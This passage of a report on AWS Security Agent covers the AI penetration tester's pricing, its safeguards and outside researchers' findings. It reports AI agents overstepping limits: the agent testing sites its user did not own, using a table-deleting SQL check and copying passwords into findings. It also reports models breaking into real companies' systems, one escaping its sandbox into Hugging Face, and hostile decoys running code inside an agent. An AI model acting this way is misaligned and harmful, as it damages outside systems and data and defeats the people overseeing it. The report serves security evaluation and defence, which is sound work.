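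Task-hours usually exceed clock time because the agent runs many tasks at once. If six tasks each run for four hours at the same time, the customer waits four hours and pays for 24 task-hours. The table shows three examples from AWS's current price page, followed by the tests of the client's application and the quiz application.

| Application | Clock time | Task-hours | Cost at $50 per task-hour |
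|---|---|---|---|
| New API (Amazon's example) | About 1 hour | 3.46 | $173 |
| Online shop (Amazon's example) | 4 hours | 24 | $1,200 |
| Complex business service (Amazon's example) | 9 h 30 min | 31.26 | $1,563 |
| Client's web application (user's test) | 7 h 56 min | 29.16 | $1,458 |
| Quiz application (user's test) | 7 h 44 min | 34.41 | $1,721 |

An application's size does not reliably predict the price of testing it. The quiz application, a personal project, used more task-hours than Amazon's example of a complex business service. Configuration mistakes also cost money. The developer's first test failed because the agent was not allowed to reach the login service, and its failed attempts to sign in used $116.50 worth of task-hours.

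Customers can limit the bill with a spending cap, which AWS added in August 2026. They can also request a free estimate before a test, according to AWS's *Pricing and billing*, though the actual cost may differ. A cap of 24 task-hours would have kept the quiz application's test to $1,200 but stopped it with almost a third of the work undone.

The developer who tested the client's application put the total cost of the 34 findings at about $1,595. That includes $135 for code review, which Amazon does not charge for while that feature is in preview. The developer paid nothing, because new customers get a two-month free trial with up to 400 task-hours of penetration testing a month. After the trial, re-testing a fixed flaw is free the first three times.

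AWS has begun charging the same hourly rate for threat modelling, although it still listed the feature as free in August. It prices Continuum for code vulnerabilities separately, at up to $200 a month per million lines of code, plus $10 per unit of AI work. In one of AWS's examples, a team with a million lines of code and 100 vulnerabilities to process pays $1,200 a month.

The developer in *AWS Security Agent* guessed that a human test of the client's application would have cost between $8,000 and $20,000. By that estimate, the agent's penetration test was 82% to 93% cheaper, in line with Amazon's claim that some customers saved up to 70–90%. Neither figure includes staff time for preparing documents and checking findings, and both are fair comparisons only if the two kinds of test are equally thorough.

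The saving also depends on how often a company tests. Testing one application every week, to keep up with weekly releases, would cost about $62,000 a year at an average of $1,200 per test. That is several times the developer's estimate for a single human test, but it covers 52 tests. A team could spend less by running full tests only before major releases, or by limiting weekly tests to the parts of the application that had changed.

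## How Amazon keeps the agent on authorised targets

A tool that proves flaws by exploiting them would be as useful to a criminal as to the software's owner. AWS says the agent works with tools from Kali Linux, a free collection of hacking software that criminals can also download and use. Technology that serves both defence and attack is called dual-use.

Criminals already use a similar tool called ARTEX, an open-source AI penetration tester that takes a goal in ordinary language and has agents carry out the attack. Moses, writing on the AWS Security Blog, reports that Amazon's decoy servers received requests from criminals' ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The security company Arete says the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, and that copies still circulate although the developer has removed the original. ARTEX is one of many AI attack tools, and the Shadowserver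 Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily internet scans for 15 such tools.

The main difference from ARTEX is that AWS runs its agent as a service, so AWS can refuse a target or stop a test. Anyone with a copy of ARTEX can aim it anywhere and remove whatever restrictions it has.

AWS has to guard against three risks. A customer could aim the agent at someone else's system. The agent could damage its target or stray beyond it. And an intruder could take over the agent, which holds passwords and source code.

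### Stopping attacks on other people's systems

Before the agent can test a public website, the customer must prove that it controls the site. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* describes two ways to do this. The customer can add a text record to the domain's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of names, or put a file with a code from AWS on the web server, neither of which a stranger can normally do. For an application on a private network, AWS checks that the domain name leads to a private address.

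Proof for one domain automatically covers its sub-domains. This saves work, but a sub-domain can lead to another company's system. For example, if an outside firm runs an online shop's help pages on a sub-domain, the shop's proof also covers the firm's system. AWS can also approve a domain manually if a customer has permission to test it but can't complete the check. The customer has to explain the permission in a support request, so the safeguard then depends on how well AWS judges that explanation.

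Someone who controls a website may also lack permission to attack it, such as a developer who can put a file on the server but has no authority to order a penetration test. AWS makes customers responsible for getting permission for every system that a test may affect, which could include a hosting company's. Its acceptable-use policy forbids customers from violating the security, integrity or availability of any network, computer or application. The policy may deter some people and gives AWS grounds to act against a customer who breaks it, but it can't block an attack.

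During a test, the network blocks requests to any address that the customer has not listed. This protects outsiders from both a dishonest customer and a straying agent, and it doesn't depend on the language model following instructions. The network also allows requests to "accessible URLs", such as another company's login service. AWS says the agent is not instructed to test these addresses, which is weaker protection than a block. AWS also warns that passwords and other test data may reach them.

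AWS also monitors attempts to reach addresses outside the approved targets. If it detects abuse, it ends every penetration test running in that customer's account. But this monitoring depends on the list of targets being correct. If a stranger's website got onto the list, an attack on it would look like an ordinary test.

### Limiting damage to the target

Even an authorised test can do harm, because the agent sends real attacks to a working application. AWS instructs the agent to choose test inputs that affect the application as little as possible. For example, if the agent finds a way to send commands to a database, it should prove the flaw by requesting the database's version number, not by deleting a table. This reduces the risk of damage, but a language model doesn't always follow instructions.

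Fixed traffic limits are more dependable. They cap how many requests the agent can make to an endpoint, so that a test doesn't overload the application. Customers can't adjust these limits themselves, and the limits don't prevent a single harmful request, such as one that cancels every open order.

AWS recommends testing before production, on a copy of the application that real customers don't use. The copy should contain no live customer data, and its passwords should not work on the real system. AWS warns that testing a live system may change or delete data, disrupt the service and set off security alarms.

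This is probably the most effective protection against damage, but it is only advice, and a good copy takes work to build. The copy has to resemble the real application closely enough for the findings to apply, without being able to affect anything real. A copy of an online shop might still email real customers or charge real cards if nobody replaced those connections. AWS's guide to testing AI agents, *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*, recommends simulating outside services where a test doesn't need the real ones.

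Customers can also limit the damage the agent might do by choosing which accounts to give it. AWS suggests accounts with ordinary user permissions, since an agent logged in as an administrator could do much more harm by mistake. With only ordinary permissions, however, the agent may miss flaws in the administrators' pages.

### Protecting the agent itself

An intruder who took over the agent could get test passwords, source code and a list of proven flaws with scripts that reproduce them. Under AWS's shared responsibility model, Amazon secures the infrastructure, the AI models and the testing agents. Customers decide who may use the service and must protect the documents, code and addresses they supply.

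AWS says it encrypts stored customer data, keeps test logs in the customer's own account and does not train models on the data. The stored data remains in the region where the customer made the request, but AWS may process the model's inputs and outputs elsewhere in the same broad area, such as the European Union. Customers can't turn this off, which could matter to those that must keep all processing in a single country.

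Encryption doesn't help if the target attacks the agent during a test. A penetration tester has to open and process whatever the target sends back, which a hostile target can exploit. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes laboratory tests in which the security firm NebuSec built seven decoy targets for ARTEX. Six got NebuSec's code to run inside the agent's working environment in 33 of 36 attempts, and the seventh succeeded in all 8. None of the successful decoys used prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a language model reads), so training a model to ignore such instructions would not have stopped them.

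These figures apply to one version of ARTEX in a laboratory and don't show how often such an attack would work on Amazon's agent, but the general problem applies to both. David recommends a fresh sandbox for each task, limited network access and no secrets inside the sandbox. An agent that has to log in can't fully follow the last recommendation, so it makes sense to give it accounts that exist only for the test.

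### Weaknesses that researchers found

Security researcher Richard Fan has done the most detailed outside check of these safeguards. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports that Fan showed a user could make AWS Security Agent test websites the user did not own. He also ran commands inside the agent's environment and gained more access there than AWS had intended.

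In March 2026, the security newsletter tl;dr sec's *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester* put the total at five vulnerabilities. Fan had published four and held back the fifth because AWS had not yet fixed it, which suggests that AWS had fixed the other four. Penetration testing became generally available only at the end of that month, so Fan presumably tested the preview. IANS's July account doesn't mention whether AWS has since fixed the fifth.

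Fan also noticed that the agent sometimes acted more aggressively than necessary. According to tl;dr sec, it sometimes checked for SQL injection with a command that deletes a database table. AWS's guidance uses this action as an example of what the agent should avoid, and on a live system it could have destroyed customer data.

In another trial, Fan gave the agent an application that exposed its users' passwords, and the agent copied them unredacted into its findings. A customer may send those findings to managers and outside auditors, which could spread the passwords further.

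Fan concluded that website owners can do little to defend themselves against unauthorised AI testing and depend heavily on the vendor's safeguards. Advisers at IANS, a security research and advisory firm, did not see his findings as a reason to avoid such tools. They recommended treating the agent as a user with dangerous powers and enforcing its limits outside the language model, "where it cannot talk its way past them", as one of the advisers, George Gerchow, put it.

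The advisers want the system to recheck ownership before every target and action, use fixed rules to block destructive actions, and require a person to approve steps that could do serious harm. AWS agrees with at least part of this, since it recommends limiting a test through network settings and access permissions in its guide to testing AI agents.

AWS Security Agent follows the principle only in part. Network blocking and traffic limits work outside the model, but choosing a harmless test input depends heavily on the model's judgement. Requiring approval for risky steps would help, but it would make it harder to run tests overnight unattended, which is the product's main attraction. Requiring approval only for commands that delete or change data might be a reasonable compromise, particularly on a live system.

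On 10 September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) disclosed a flaw, unrelated to a model's judgement, in two companion tools that connect AWS Security Agent to other software: a plugin and a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Neither tool checked who owned the online storage that received a customer's code, so an attacker might have obtained the code and any passwords in it.

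An outside researcher, Nadav Claude Cohen, reported the problem. AWS fixed the plugin in version 1.1.0 and the server in version 0.2.0. Updating doesn't take back storage that a stranger has already registered, so AWS also tells customers to check that the storage belongs to their own account. The bulletin doesn't report that anyone exploited the flaw.

### Break-ins by other companies' models

In 2026 several AI models entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. None of these incidents involved AWS Security Agent, but the models were doing similar work, and the limits on them failed.

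*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

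In July, according to tl;dr sec, an agent in an OpenAI hacking evaluation escaped from its sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions.

Barriers outside the model are therefore necessary, but they can fail too. People set up Anthropic's barrier incorrectly, and OpenAI's had a flaw that the agent itself discovered. Amazon's network block could in principle fail in either way. Nobody needs to tell AWS Security Agent that its targets are imaginary, so it has less reason to mistake a real company for part of an exercise. But it routinely attacks real applications, so a mistake in the list of targets could do harm immediately.

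### Faster attackers and restricted models

Amazon argues that defenders should have such powerful tools because attackers already have them. AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in *Building AI defenses at scale* in April 2026 that government hackers and ransomware gangs were using AI to expand their operations. Moses describes a criminal with limited skills who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries.

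*AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) describes a more striking case, which Amazon published on 3 December. An intruder entered an Amazon decoy that posed as an MCP server and offered fake tools, including one that gave out cloud passwords. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the tools' descriptions, the intruder picked out and used the password tool. Over the next 12.7 minutes, it took 94 actions, about one every eight seconds, without a syntax error. It tried five ways to copy out the fake data, switching whenever one failed.

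Amazon concluded with "moderate confidence" that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent, because a person would have been slower and an ordinary script could not have handled unfamiliar tools. But Amazon acknowledged that a carefully written script could have been as fast, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*. The decoy also exposed its passwords, so the case is better evidence of how quickly an attacker can act once inside than of its ability to break through good defences. Amazon also sells products that address this threat.

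In April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that only approved organisations could use this Anthropic model, one of the best at hacking, through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Anthropic and AWS gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers, so that defenders would have time to repair their code before such hacking abilities became common.

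AWS says that AWS Continuum for code vulnerabilities uses "multiple frontier cyber models" and chooses one for each task, so customers get the findings without obtaining the models. AWS doesn't name the models on its page, and it makes this claim only about the code product, not about penetration testing.

This arrangement could limit misuse. Continuum customers submit code and receive findings and fixes, while AWS chooses the model, writes its instructions and runs the exploits in a sandbox. Customers therefore don't have the direct access that would let them ask the model for an attack on any target and try to get around its refusals. AWS could also detect suspicious patterns across many customers, which is impossible with a tool like ARTEX that runs on the attacker's own machines.

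It could also let companies that no AI developer has approved benefit from a restricted model's abilities. In most cases that is good, because the company only wants to repair its own software. But an attacker can use a proven exploit without access to the model that produced it. Ownership is also harder to prove for code than for websites, because anyone can copy an open-source program. A customer could submit a widely used program, receive a working exploit, and attack other organisations that run the program before its developers have a fix.

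Much therefore depends on whom AWS lets in. In August, companies still had to request access to Continuum for code vulnerabilities, so AWS could turn away applicants it didn't trust. Now that the product seems to have left preview, AWS may have to rely more on checking what customers submit and watching how they use the results.
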